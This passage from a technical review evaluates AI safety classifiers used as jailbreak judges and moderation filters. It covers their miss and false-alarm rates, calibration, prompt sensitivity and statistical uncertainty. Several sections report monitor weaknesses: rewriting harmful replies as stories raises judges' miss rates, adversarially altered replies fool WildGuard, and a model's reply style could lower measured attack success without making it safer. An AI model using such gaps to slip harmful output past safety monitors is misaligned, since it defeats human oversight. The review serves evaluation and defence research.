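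Scores from the same judge are comparable only if everyone runs it the same way. The classifier's prompt has a slot for the requested behaviour, and because attacks often disguise the request, an evaluator can enter either the plain or the disguised version. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, tried both on the same saved replies from one attack method, and the share labelled harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. A paper that names the HarmBench classifier as its judge should also report which version of the request it entered, since this can matter more than the choice of judge.

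### JailbreakBench's 300 replies

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) came out two months after HarmBench and uses a different judge. Its team built a set of labelled replies for comparing judges, which other researchers have since reused. They took requests from AdvBench, an older list of harmful requests, and ran three attack methods on them to get 200 replies. Three experts labelled each reply, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the majority label became the reference. The team then added 100 harmless examples from XSTest, a collection of innocent questions that resemble harmful ones. Of the 300 replies, 110 are unsafe and 190 are safe.

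The 200 attack replies have limited variety because 160 of them came from Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023. The other 40 came from two Llama models and Mistral.

Chao and colleagues tested six judges and, unlike most guard-model developers, published both error rates. The counts in brackets follow from the published percentages.

| Judge | Agreement with majority label | Miss rate (of 110) | False-alarm rate (of 190) |
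|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, prompted | 90.7% | 5.5% (6) | 11.6% (22) |
| GPT-4, prompted | 90.3% | 9.1% (10) | 10.0% (19) |
| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | 87.7% | 10.9% (12) | 13.2% (25) |
| HarmBench classifier (13B) | 78.3% | 12.7% (14) | 26.8% (51) |
| Llama Guard (7B) | 72.0% | 60.9% (67) | 9.0% (17) |
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 9.1% (10) | 64.2% (122) |

Llama-3-70B labelled 272 of the 300 replies correctly and GPT-4 labelled 271. JailbreakBench chose Llama-3-70B because its weights are public, which HarmBench's developers also wanted in a judge. JailbreakBench also considered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but that model often refused to act as a judge.

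The HarmBench classifier's agreement was 15 points lower on the 300 replies than on its own validation set. Chao and colleagues trace its high false-alarm rate, 26.8%, to the XSTest examples. This is likely because its developers trained it only on replies to HarmBench's requests, all of which are harmful. A reply that does what such a request asks is nearly always harmful, so the classifier had little chance to learn that a helpful answer to an innocent question is fine, although this is one of its rules. It would probably raise fewer false alarms in an ordinary attack test, where every request is harmful. The rate would be a serious concern for a live filter, which handles mostly innocent questions.

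The choice of judge affects published scores. Chao and colleagues reported that GCG, an attack that automatically searches for text to append to a request, succeeded on 3% of requests against Llama 2 7B. *HarmBench* had reported 31.8% for the same attack and model. Chao and colleagues attributed their lower GCG results mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge. Nobody has separated the two effects, so we don't know how much of the 29-point gap is due to the judge.

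The team released the 300 replies, the reference labels and each automated judge's output, so anyone can recompute the error rates or look up which replies a judge got wrong.

### Four open judges on 100 of the replies

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested the HarmBench classifier and three newer guard models on 100 replies drawn at random from the set, 50 unsafe and 50 safe.

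| Judge | Accuracy | Miss rate (of 50) | False-alarm rate (of 50) | Miss rate after rewriting as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| HarmBench classifier (13B) | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful replies, possibly as much because of its threshold as because of the model itself. Eiras and colleagues ran every judge with its default settings, and *SEA-SafeguardBench* found that ShieldGemma performed best at a threshold much lower than the usual 0.5.

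The last column comes from a test of whether writing style affects the judges. Eiras and colleagues had another language model rewrite every reply in three styles (a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story) while keeping the meaning and the keywords. They then collected new human labels on the rewritten replies, without showing the old ones. The new labels matched the originals for all of the lists and stories and 99% of the news reports, so the harmful replies were still harmful after rewriting.

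Lists made little difference. Stories raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate from 0.12 to 0.36 and lowered its false-alarm rate from 0.22 to 0.14. If half of the replies were harmful, these changes would cut the rate it reports from 55% to 39%. News reports doubled its miss rate to 0.24. Llama Guard 3, by contrast, had one fewer miss and three more false alarms on stories. People often disguise harmful requests as fiction, and models often answer such requests with fiction. If a developer's model learned to answer in that style, its attack success rate under the HarmBench classifier could fall without the model becoming any safer.

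Eiras and colleagues also tested replies deliberately altered to mislead a judge, and some of these completely fooled WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges.

### What 50 harmful replies can show

Llama Guard 3's miss rate of 0.04 is two errors in 50. With so few errors, luck in the choice of replies matters a great deal. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with an observed share $\hat{p}$ among $n$ items:

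$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96. With $\hat{p} = 0.04$ and $n = 50$, the interval is centred at 0.073 with a half-width of 0.062, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 13.5%. An exact binomial calculation gives a similar range, 0.5% to 13.7%.

The same arithmetic shows which differences between the four judges are reliable. WildGuard made one error fewer than Llama Guard 3 in 100 replies, which is no evidence that it is better. The HarmBench classifier's six misses give an interval of 5.6% to 23.8%, which overlaps with Llama Guard 3's, so even a threefold difference in miss rate is uncertain. ShieldGemma's interval, 37% to 63%, lies well above the others, so it did have a higher miss rate at its default settings.

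The effect of stories on the HarmBench classifier is also statistically significant, because the test compares the same replies before and after they were rewritten. Misses rose from 6 to 18. An exact McNemar test checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would allow. Even in the least favourable case, where the classifier caught all six replies it had originally missed but missed 18 others, the p-value is about 0.02. WildGuard's rise from one miss to six is less certain, with a p-value between 0.06 and 0.13 depending on which replies changed.

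Eiras and colleagues could have had narrower intervals for the original replies without more labelling. They cut the set to 100 to balance safe and unsafe replies, but miss and false-alarm rates don't require a balanced set. Using all 110 unsafe replies would have made the interval for a miss rate about a third narrower. An evaluator would need around 370 unsafe replies to estimate a miss rate near 4% to within two percentage points either way.

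Newer test sets are not much larger. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges on two sets of labelled replies, one of 400, built partly from JailbreakBench's questions, and one of 330. Only 73 replies in the second set are successful attacks. A judge that missed three of them would have a miss rate of 4.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 11.4%.

### Possible overlap with training data

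Sampling error is easy to calculate, but it is harder to establish whether the newer judges were trained on some of the test material. Eiras and colleagues point out that WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 all came out after the JailbreakBench set, and that their developers may have trained them on it or on similarly made data. HarmBench's classifier is older than the set, so its developers could not have done so.

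In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras and colleagues describe the set as drawn partly from HarmBench, and suggest that this might also give the HarmBench classifier an advantage of its own. They seem to have confused the set with JailbreakBench's separate list of 100 harmful requests, which does borrow from HarmBench. According to JailbreakBench's appendix, the attack replies in the set answer AdvBench requests and the rest come from XSTest. Any advantage would be indirect, since HarmBench's developers modelled their standard requests partly on AdvBench.

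None of these papers checked whether the classifiers' training data overlapped with this set, and the indirect evidence is mixed. ShieldGemma came out after the set and still did worst. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 kept their accuracy within two points when the replies were rewritten as lists or news reports, so they probably hadn't simply memorised the wording. But AdvBench's requests have circulated since 2023, and a model trained on many answers to them would classify these replies more accurately than replies to new requests, even after rewording.

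WildGuard was 93% accurate on the JailbreakBench subset but has done much worse on other material. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared it with human labels on 140 replies for *MUSE*, a platform for testing models over several turns of conversation, counting partial help with a harmful request as harmful. WildGuard agreed with the labels on 72.9% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.44. Overlap may not explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues deliberately picked many borderline cases, and even two people labelling 50 of the replies reached a kappa of only 0.69. On 1,175 replies to undisguised requests, WildGuard agreed with their GPT-5.2 judge 98.3% of the time, but models had refused nearly all of those requests, which made the replies easy to classify.

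## Nine guard models tested for overconfidence

Some operators may want to use a guard model's confidence as well as its label, for example to send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. This works only if the model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues tested whether this holds for nine guard models on twelve public datasets, in a paper presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025.

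The nine guard models were three versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard, the 13B and 7B HarmBench classifiers, MD-Judge (a 7B model that labels only replies), and two 7B Aegis guards from NVIDIA, one stricter than the other. Of the twelve datasets, seven contain prompts, four contain replies, and one is HarmBench's validation set with its attack prompts.

Liu and colleagues took each model's confidence from the logits of its two label tokens, renormalised as described earlier, and calculated the ECE with 15 bins. They excluded hosted moderation services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities. They also excluded ShieldGemma because it checks one type of harm per run, while the datasets mix many.

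### Results by model

The table gives each model's average ECE, with the lowest and highest result on any single dataset in brackets.

| Model | ECE on prompts (7 sets) | ECE on replies (4 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (7B) | 28.5% (9.0–68.1) | 22.7% (14.2–29.1) |
| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | 22.9% (12.2–34.7) | 23.2% (12.8–29.9) |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 16.1% (7.6–33.4) | 24.0% (11.1–32.3) |
| Aegis Defensive (7B) | 22.7% (8.0–50.5) | 26.1% (18.1–30.9) |
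| Aegis Permissive (7B) | 22.0% (8.2–59.4) | 19.4% (15.2–25.6) |
| WildGuard (7B) | 14.4% (4.4–33.8) | 18.8% (12.8–23.3) |
| MD-Judge (7B) | – | 11.4% (7.7–17.7) |
| HarmBench classifier (7B) | – | 17.8% (13.1–25.6) |
| HarmBench classifier (13B) | – | 28.0% (15.1–52.5) |

WildGuard had the lowest average on prompts and MD-Judge the lowest on replies. Both averages are above 10%, which Liu and colleagues consider poor. One result, 52.5% on WildGuard's test replies, greatly raises the 13B HarmBench classifier's average, which would be 19.8% without it. Most of those replies are harmless, and the classifier's many false alarms on harmless JailbreakBench answers suggest that it wrongly flagged many harmless replies here too.

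Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions on WildGuard's test prompts with more than 90% confidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident, though in their appendix they exempt three of the nine, MD-Judge and the two Aegis models. Guo and colleagues had earlier found a likely cause in other neural networks. Once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still reduce the training loss by raising confidence, and the network's confidence on new data then exceeds its accuracy.

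### How much of the error is overconfidence?

Overconfidence can't explain all these figures. Confidence can't go above 100%, so in any bin it can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong labels in that bin. A guard that mislabels 20% of a dataset can therefore get at most 20 points of ECE from overconfidence. Liu and colleagues also published miss and false-alarm rates for the three Llama Guard models, which give the overall share of wrong labels. In 19 of the 21 prompt results for these models, the ECE is higher than that share. Llama Guard 2, for example, mislabelled 21% of WildGuard's test prompts but had an ECE of 26.8%.

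Either the models were also underconfident on many items, or the error rates and the ECEs were not calculated from the same outputs. A later study gives some reason to suspect the second. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured several of the same models on some of the same datasets:

| Dataset | Llama Guard 3: wrong labels (Liu) | Llama Guard 3: ECE (Liu) | Llama Guard 3: ECE (Lek) | WildGuard: ECE (Liu) | WildGuard: ECE (Lek) |
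|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 14.5% | 7.7% | 19.8% | 8.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13.0% | 13.9% | 7.1% | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| XSTest | 9.6% | 13.9% | 7.7% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| BeaverTails | 27.2% | 32.3% | 26.6% | 23.2% | 12.7% |

The newer ECEs are lower in every row, often by about half, and for Llama Guard 3 they are all below the share of wrong labels. Liu's figures may therefore be too high, although neither paper explains the difference. In both studies, calibration varies widely between datasets.

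### Datasets with only harmful prompts

Two of the seven prompt sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench's plain prompts, contain only harmful prompts, which alone can produce a large ECE. Suppose a guard gives 100 texts an 80% probability of being unsafe, and 80 of them are unsafe. It gives another 900 texts a 10% probability, and 90 of them are unsafe. These probabilities match the actual rates, so the guard's ECE is zero. When tested on only the 170 unsafe texts, the same guard labels 80 correctly with 80% confidence, a gap of 20 points, and 90 incorrectly with 90% confidence, a gap of 90 points. Its ECE is then (80 × 0.20 + 90 × 0.90) / 170, or 57%.

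Llama Guard has the highest ECE in the table of results by model, 68.1% on the HarmBench prompts. It missed half of them. Some of the prompts ask for copyrighted text, which Llama Guard's original six harm categories don't cover. Excluding the two sets that contain only harmful prompts, the six models' average ECEs on prompts range from 15.5% to 20.7%, and Aegis Permissive has the lowest rather than WildGuard.

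The same problem affects the WildGuard result quoted earlier, an F1 of 92.8% with an ECE of 34.9% on HarmBench's attack prompts. Liu and colleagues present it as a warning that an accurate guard can have unreliable confidence. All of these prompts carry harmful requests, so there can be no false alarms, and an F1 of 92.8% corresponds to a miss rate of about 13%. Overconfidence can therefore explain at most 13 of the 35 points of ECE. If the ECE is right, the rest must come from predictions where WildGuard was underconfident.

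Disguising the prompts seems to make calibration worse. Llama Guard 3's ECE was 8.8% on HarmBench's plain prompts and 46.2% on the attack prompts, and WildGuard's rose from 6.3% to 34.9%, although both sets contain only harmful prompts. Liu and colleagues checked whether the unusual length of many attack prompts caused this. Length is an unlikely cause, because the first Llama Guard was about equally miscalibrated at all lengths, and Llama Guard 3 was better calibrated on the longest prompts than on the shortest.

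The six models that label both prompts and replies had an average ECE of 51% on the attack prompts and 20% on the replies to them. Liu and colleagues suggest that attacks change the prompts more than they change the replies. But fewer than half of the replies are harmful, so part of the difference may again come from the mix of labels.

### Calibration and the model that wrote the reply

Liu and colleagues also grouped the replies to attack prompts by the chat model that wrote them. The table shows F1 and then ECE for five of the ten chat models.

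| Guard model | Llama 2 (69 replies) | Qwen (62) | Vicuna (68) | Koala (59) | Zephyr (33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.4 / 10.5 | 66.7 / 23.0 | 64.0 / 28.0 | 74.6 / 27.4 | 72.7 / 38.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0 / 27.4 | 82.4 / 17.1 | 83.3 / 20.5 | 77.5 / 36.5 | 87.7 / 23.1 |
| HarmBench 13B | 70.6 / 23.5 | 100.0 / 6.4 | 90.9 / 16.0 | 88.9 / 26.7 | 94.5 / 20.1 |
| MD-Judge | 55.6 / 24.1 | 79.1 / 14.4 | 74.2 / 19.9 | 75.3 / 26.2 | 92.6 / 17.9 |
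| WildGuard | 80.0 / 17.0 | 91.3 / 9.2 | 89.9 / 11.2 | 81.6 / 37.3 | 94.5 / 21.3 |

F1 and ECE often varied independently. The first Llama Guard had both its lowest F1 and its lowest ECE on Llama 2's replies. WildGuard's F1 was about the same on replies from Llama 2 and Koala, but its ECE was more than twice as high on Koala's. So someone using one of these guards to compare two chat models can't assume that 90% confidence means the same thing for both.

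Liu and colleagues suspect that training a guard on replies from a single family of chat models makes it less reliable on replies from other families. The first Llama Guard fits this explanation, since its developers trained it on replies from Meta's own models. WildGuard fits less well, because its ECE ranged from 9% to 37% even though its training replies came from a variety of models.

Some of the variation is noise, because the groups are small. If a perfectly calibrated guard labelled 33 replies and its confidence values were spread evenly over five bins, chance alone would give it an ECE of roughly 12%. But all nine guards had an ECE of zero on GPT-4's replies, which were clear refusals and easy to label.

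### Temperature scaling

The researchers then tried three ways to correct the probabilities without retraining the models. Temperature scaling needs labelled examples. One runs the guard on them, records the two label logits for each, and divides all the logits by the same positive number $T$, the temperature:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}/T}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}/T} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}/T}}$$

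The best $T$ minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of $-\log$ of the probability the model gives to the correct label. This measure penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Suppose a guard labels 100 replies, the winning logit is always 3.5 higher than the other, and 85 labels are right. Its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-3.5})$, or 97%, so it is overconfident by 12 points. The negative log-likelihood is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, so $3.5/T = \ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$ and $T = 2.02$. After scaling, the guard's confidence is 85% on every reply and its ECE is zero.

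The same 15 labels are still wrong, because scaling never moves a probability across the usual cut-off of 50%. Labels can change at a stricter cut-off, such as 90%, where this guard would flag replies before scaling but none afterwards unless the operator lowered the cut-off to match.

Scaling also keeps the texts in the same order from least to most suspicious, so it can't help much with a guard that scores almost every text at one extreme or the other. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one.

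### Contextual and batch calibration

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, designed it for general-purpose models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. They replaced the text to be classified with an empty input such as "N/A". In a sentiment task, the model should then give "positive" and "negative" 50% each, but GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. They treated the excess as bias and divided it out, much as one zeroes a scale before weighing something. For a guard, the corrected probability of each label $y$ is

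$$\hat{p}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid \text{text})\,/\,b(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid \text{text})\,/\,b(y')}$$

where $b(y)$ is the probability of $y$ for the empty input. Liu and colleagues used a single space.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, replaced the empty input with real data. In their method, $b(y)$ is the average probability of each label over a batch of $M$ unlabelled texts:

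$$b(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid \text{text}_i)$$

With two labels, both methods amount to flagging a text when its original probability of "unsafe" exceeds $b(\text{unsafe})$ instead of 50%. They can therefore change labels, unlike temperature scaling.

Contextual calibration suits safety classification less well than sentiment classification, because an empty review is neither positive nor negative, whereas an empty prompt is safe. A guard that labels it safe is not biased. WildGuard gave a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction lowered its cut-off for flagging text as harmful from 50% to 0.5%. Its ECE fell to nearly zero on the two datasets that contain only harmful examples, where flagging everything is correct, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which is mostly harmless.

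Batch calibration has trouble with all-harmful sets for the opposite reason. If a guard rightly gives every text in a batch a high probability of being unsafe, the method treats this as bias and raises the cut-off. With batch calibration, Llama Guard 3's ECE on SimpleSafetyTests rose from 7.6% to 24.9%.

### How much the three methods helped

The next table averages Liu's results over models and datasets.

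| Correction | Data needed | Average ECE, prompts (6 models) | Average ECE, replies (9 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.1% | 21.3% |
| Temperature scaling | Labelled examples | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| Contextual calibration | None | 21.5% | 26.4% |
| Batch calibration | Unlabelled texts | 25.7% | 21.4% |

Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts and temperature scaling for replies. The evidence for contextual calibration is thin, because it lowered the average ECE of five models by 0.2 to 2.9 points but raised WildGuard's by 9.7. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE on replies for eight of the nine models, by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and raised MD-Judge's by 3.1. The tables of corrected results give only ECEs, so readers can't see how many labels the other two methods changed, or whether those changes were improvements.

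Contextual calibration did badly on replies partly because no single empty input represents a conversation. Zhou and colleagues had seen it fail on other tasks that pair two texts, such as a question and a possible answer. When both were "N/A", the model labelled them a match. A guard model's verdict on an empty reply depends on the prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank reply a 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt and 16% after an unsafe one. Lek and colleagues found a similar effect with real text. When they attached 250 safe replies to unsafe prompts instead of safe ones, the share that WildGuard labelled unsafe rose by 31 percentage points.

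Temperature scaling might have done better with temperatures fitted on data more like the test sets. Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used for fitting resemble those the classifier will label later, but Liu's team fitted each temperature on XSTest and used it on all the other datasets. They also tried fitting on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data. On WildGuard's test prompts, the first Llama Guard's ECE was 28.6% without scaling, 26.0% with the XSTest temperature and 19.9% with the WildGuard one. For replies, the XSTest temperature made the calibration of Llama Guard 2 and 3 slightly worse, while the WildGuard temperature improved it.

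Other studies also suggest that the choice of data matters more than the method. Hu fitted the temperature on half of the data, tested it on the other half, and still found the large reductions in ECE described earlier. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature on ordinary prompts, replies and synthetic agent logs, then tested their 0.6-billion-parameter guard on unfamiliar log formats and policies. Its average ECE fell only from 30% to 18%. A training loss that penalised overconfidence more than underconfidence brought it down to 8%.

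Replacing the guard's own confidence with a second model's estimate doesn't remove the problem. *CorrectGuard* (2026) describes models trained to predict whether a guard's decision is correct. On unseen datasets, the best had an ECE of 20.6%. They were still good at ranking decisions from doubtful to reliable, which may be enough for choosing which cases to send to a reviewer.

### Why one ECE is hard to compare with another

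An ECE depends on how the researcher sorts the predictions into bins. With two labels, confidence can't be lower than 50%, so predictions can fall into only eight of Liu's 15 bins, and most end up in the top one or two. Errors inside a bin can cancel. For example, a guard might be right 94% of the time when its confidence is 99%, and 99% of the time when its confidence is 94%. Both groups of predictions fall in the top bin. If they are the same size, the gap between the bin's average confidence and its accuracy is zero, even though both confidence values are wrong.

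ECE also depends on the reference labels. A guard that applied its own policy perfectly and with full confidence would have an ECE of 10% on a dataset whose annotators disagreed with that policy on a tenth of the items. The Llama Guard models' ECE of about 30% on BeaverTails is probably due in part to that dataset's stricter definition of harm.

Researchers testing a guard with more than two labels must also choose how to convert them to safe and unsafe. Lek and colleagues used Qwen3Guard's strict mode and found an ECE of 28.8% for the 0.6B version on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Pham and colleagues reported 4.5% for the same model and dataset. They also converted its labels to safe and unsafe, but do not say how they treated the "controversial" label. A difference in that treatment may explain the gap.

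Some researchers report the Brier score alongside the ECE. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of "unsafe" and the true label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) explains that the score also reflects how well a model tells the two classes apart, with lower scores being better. On a dataset where half the texts are harmful, a guard that gives every text a probability of 50% has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.25. A guard that gives every harmful text 90% and every harmless text 10% has an ECE of 10% but a Brier score of 0.01.

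### Calibration figures published since 2024

Liu and colleagues asked developers to measure confidence calibration whenever they release a guard model. Large developers have mostly not done so. Of the releases compared earlier, Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard came out after the request, and none includes an ECE with its main results.

Academic papers report calibration more often, usually to show the advantage of a new model or training method. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to treat paraphrases alike also cut their ECE on BeaverTails by 35–40%, though the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of 23% or more. *ProbGuard* (2026) used existing guards as a baseline for estimating risk and found that Llama Guard 3's ECE ranged from 23% to 42%.

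Lek and colleagues made the widest comparison, publishing ECEs, Brier scores and negative log-likelihoods for 13 guards on seven datasets. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well the text fits each label instead of predicting a label directly. It had the lowest average ECE, 8.8%, followed by Llama Guard 3 at 9.5% and WildGuard at 10.9%. Qwen3Guard 8B ranked texts best of all 13 but had an average ECE of 13.8%. Lek and colleagues also plotted how often each guard was wrong with more than 90% confidence. An operator who sends only doubtful cases to a reviewer would miss these mistakes.

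## General-purpose models, guard models and larger models on the same items

A safety classifier can be a guard model, a general-purpose chat model of similar size with a suitable prompt, or a much larger model. Researchers can't tell which is best from developers' own scores, because a model's score may change by tens of points between test sets. Several research groups have therefore run different kinds of models on the same items.

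### Chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters

Hu built Safety-Flag, the balanced test mentioned earlier, by taking about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks. BeaverTails pairs prompts with replies, while the other six contain mostly user prompts, lines of dialogue, statements about social groups, or (in the Ethics benchmark) short descriptions of right and wrong actions. Each chat model received the same instruction to answer (A) to flag the text or (B) to leave it. Hu released the item lists and every model's label and confidence for each item, so anyone can recompute the error rates.

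The items keep the labels from their original benchmarks. As a check, two larger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabelled 150 of them. Their labels agreed well with the originals, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.87, but less well on the 25 items from the Aegis benchmark, where the kappas were 0.68 and 0.61.

| Model | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.827 | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% |
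| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.745 | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.678 | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% |
| *For scale:* Qwen2.5-32B | 0.864 | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| *For scale:* gpt-5.4-mini | 0.856 | 9.7% | 19.4% | – |

The two least accurate models were Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged most of the harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B, which missed most of the harmful ones, including 94% of those in BeaverTails. The best 9-billion-parameter model scored within four points of Qwen2.5-32B. Hu ran Qwen2.5-32B only once, and partly in compressed form.

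Hu also calculated which of six chat models, the five small ones and Qwen2.5-32B, would have the lowest weighted error rate at different levels of prevalence. When misses and false alarms count equally and 5% of the content is harmful, OLMo does best, with 0.12 errors per item. But a rule that flags nothing would make only 0.05 errors per item, fewer than any model in the study. At such low prevalence, these models are worth running only if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

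### Swapping the answer letters

Some of these differences come from the prompt. Hu reran four models on three of the benchmarks with the answer letters swapped, so that (A) meant leaving the text alone. The rates below are averages over those three benchmarks.

| Model | False alarms / misses, original letters | False alarms / misses, letters swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% / 6% | 8% / 25% |
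| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% / 25% | 14% / 20% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6% / 43% | 36% / 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% / 7% | 37% / 11% |

Gemma and Llama favored (A) whatever it meant, and OLMo favored (B). Hu attributes this bias only to Gemma and OLMo, because only their main type of error reversed when the letters were swapped. But the swap also lowered Llama's false-alarm rate by 51 points and raised its accuracy on these benchmarks from 52% to 76%, level with OLMo's. Rewording the instruction without moving the letters also cut Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%. Llama therefore ranks last in the main table partly because of the prompt used.

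Gemma and OLMo kept almost the same accuracy after the swap, but their errors changed direction. Someone who validated either model by accuracy alone would not notice this change, even though it could greatly alter the reported harmful rate.

### Sending uncertain items to people

To see whether human review would help, Hu ranked each model's labels by confidence, set aside the least confident half for a person to check, and counted the errors in the rest. The error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma, from 20.5% to 8.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. OLMo improved least, from 32.2% to 24.7%, even though it had the lowest ECE of the five smaller models. Many of its misses had high confidence, so they stayed in the unchecked half.

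Reviewing half of all items is expensive. With only a fifth set aside, Qwen2.5-7B still made errors on 13.7% of the remainder.

The models also rated their own confidence from 1 to 10. For all six chat models, these ratings were better calibrated (lower ECE) than the token probabilities, but they were worse at separating right labels from wrong ones. The token probabilities are therefore more useful for choosing which items to review.

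### Guard models on the same texts

Hu ran four guard models on six of the seven benchmarks, leaving out Ethics because the guards' policies don't cover ordinary wrongdoing. Three of the guards are each related to one of the chat models, which allows a rough test of what fine-tuning adds at the same size. The chat models' rates below are averages over the same six benchmarks.

| Guard model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | Related chat model | False alarms | Misses |
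|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% | Mistral-7B | 40% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% | Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 9% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% | Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 8% |
| Aegis (7B) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% | – | – | – |

The chat models averaged a false alarm rate of 32.9% and an ECE of 20.5%, and all four guards were lower on both. Llama-3.1-8B accounts for much of the gap in false alarms. Without it, the chat models' average drops to about 23%. One chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a lower false alarm rate (16%) than the guard Aegis.

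WildGuard had a third as many false alarms as Mistral and about the same miss rate. ShieldGemma avoided false alarms but had many more misses, and its overall accuracy was about 73%, compared with 82% for the Gemma chat model. The comparison is approximate because each guard used its own prompt and policy, while the chat models used Hu's multiple-choice question.

ShieldGemma labeled most of the harmful BeaverTails items as safe, partly because its policy names four types of harm and BeaverTails has 14 categories. A researcher who needs the BeaverTails categories would still have to count these items as misses. ShieldGemma's default threshold, which is probably too high, may also contribute to its miss rate.

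WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage on the benchmarks that share their names, because their developers had trained them on overlapping data. But even if WildGuard had made no errors on its own benchmark, its accuracy on the other five would still be about 86%, the same as Qwen2.5-32B's. Less direct overlap, such as shared sources of prompts, could also have affected the results. When Hu excluded the known overlaps, the guards' average expected calibration error (ECE) was still 13%, well below the chat models' 20.5%.

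### A 4B model ahead of 12B and 20B models

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 items and concluded that larger models are not safer. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, catching 83.97% of the harmful items. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, caught 33%, and gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion, caught 25%.

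They rank the models by recall because they consider a miss more dangerous than a false alarm. That may suit some live filters, but recall doesn't count false alarms, so a rule that flags everything has a recall of 100%. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as harmful | 16% | 46% | 70% |
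| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as harmless | 53% | 7% | 68% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | 23% | 31% | 73% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 26% | 33% | 71% |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 31% | 25% | 72% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 67% | 11% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 75% | 7% | 56% |
| A rule that flags everything | 0% | 100% | 55% |

The model with the highest recall flagged nearly half of the harmless items. If its middle label, "controversial", is counted as harmless, it drops to tenth in recall, while its accuracy falls by less than three points. Ranking by accuracy favours models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For most of the models, the paper's confusion matrices imply even higher false-alarm rates than its precision figures do, so the exact rates are uncertain.

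The threshold can't explain all of the difference between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. When "controversial" counted as harmless, the two models had about the same false-alarm rate, but Qwen3Guard caught almost twice as many harmful items.

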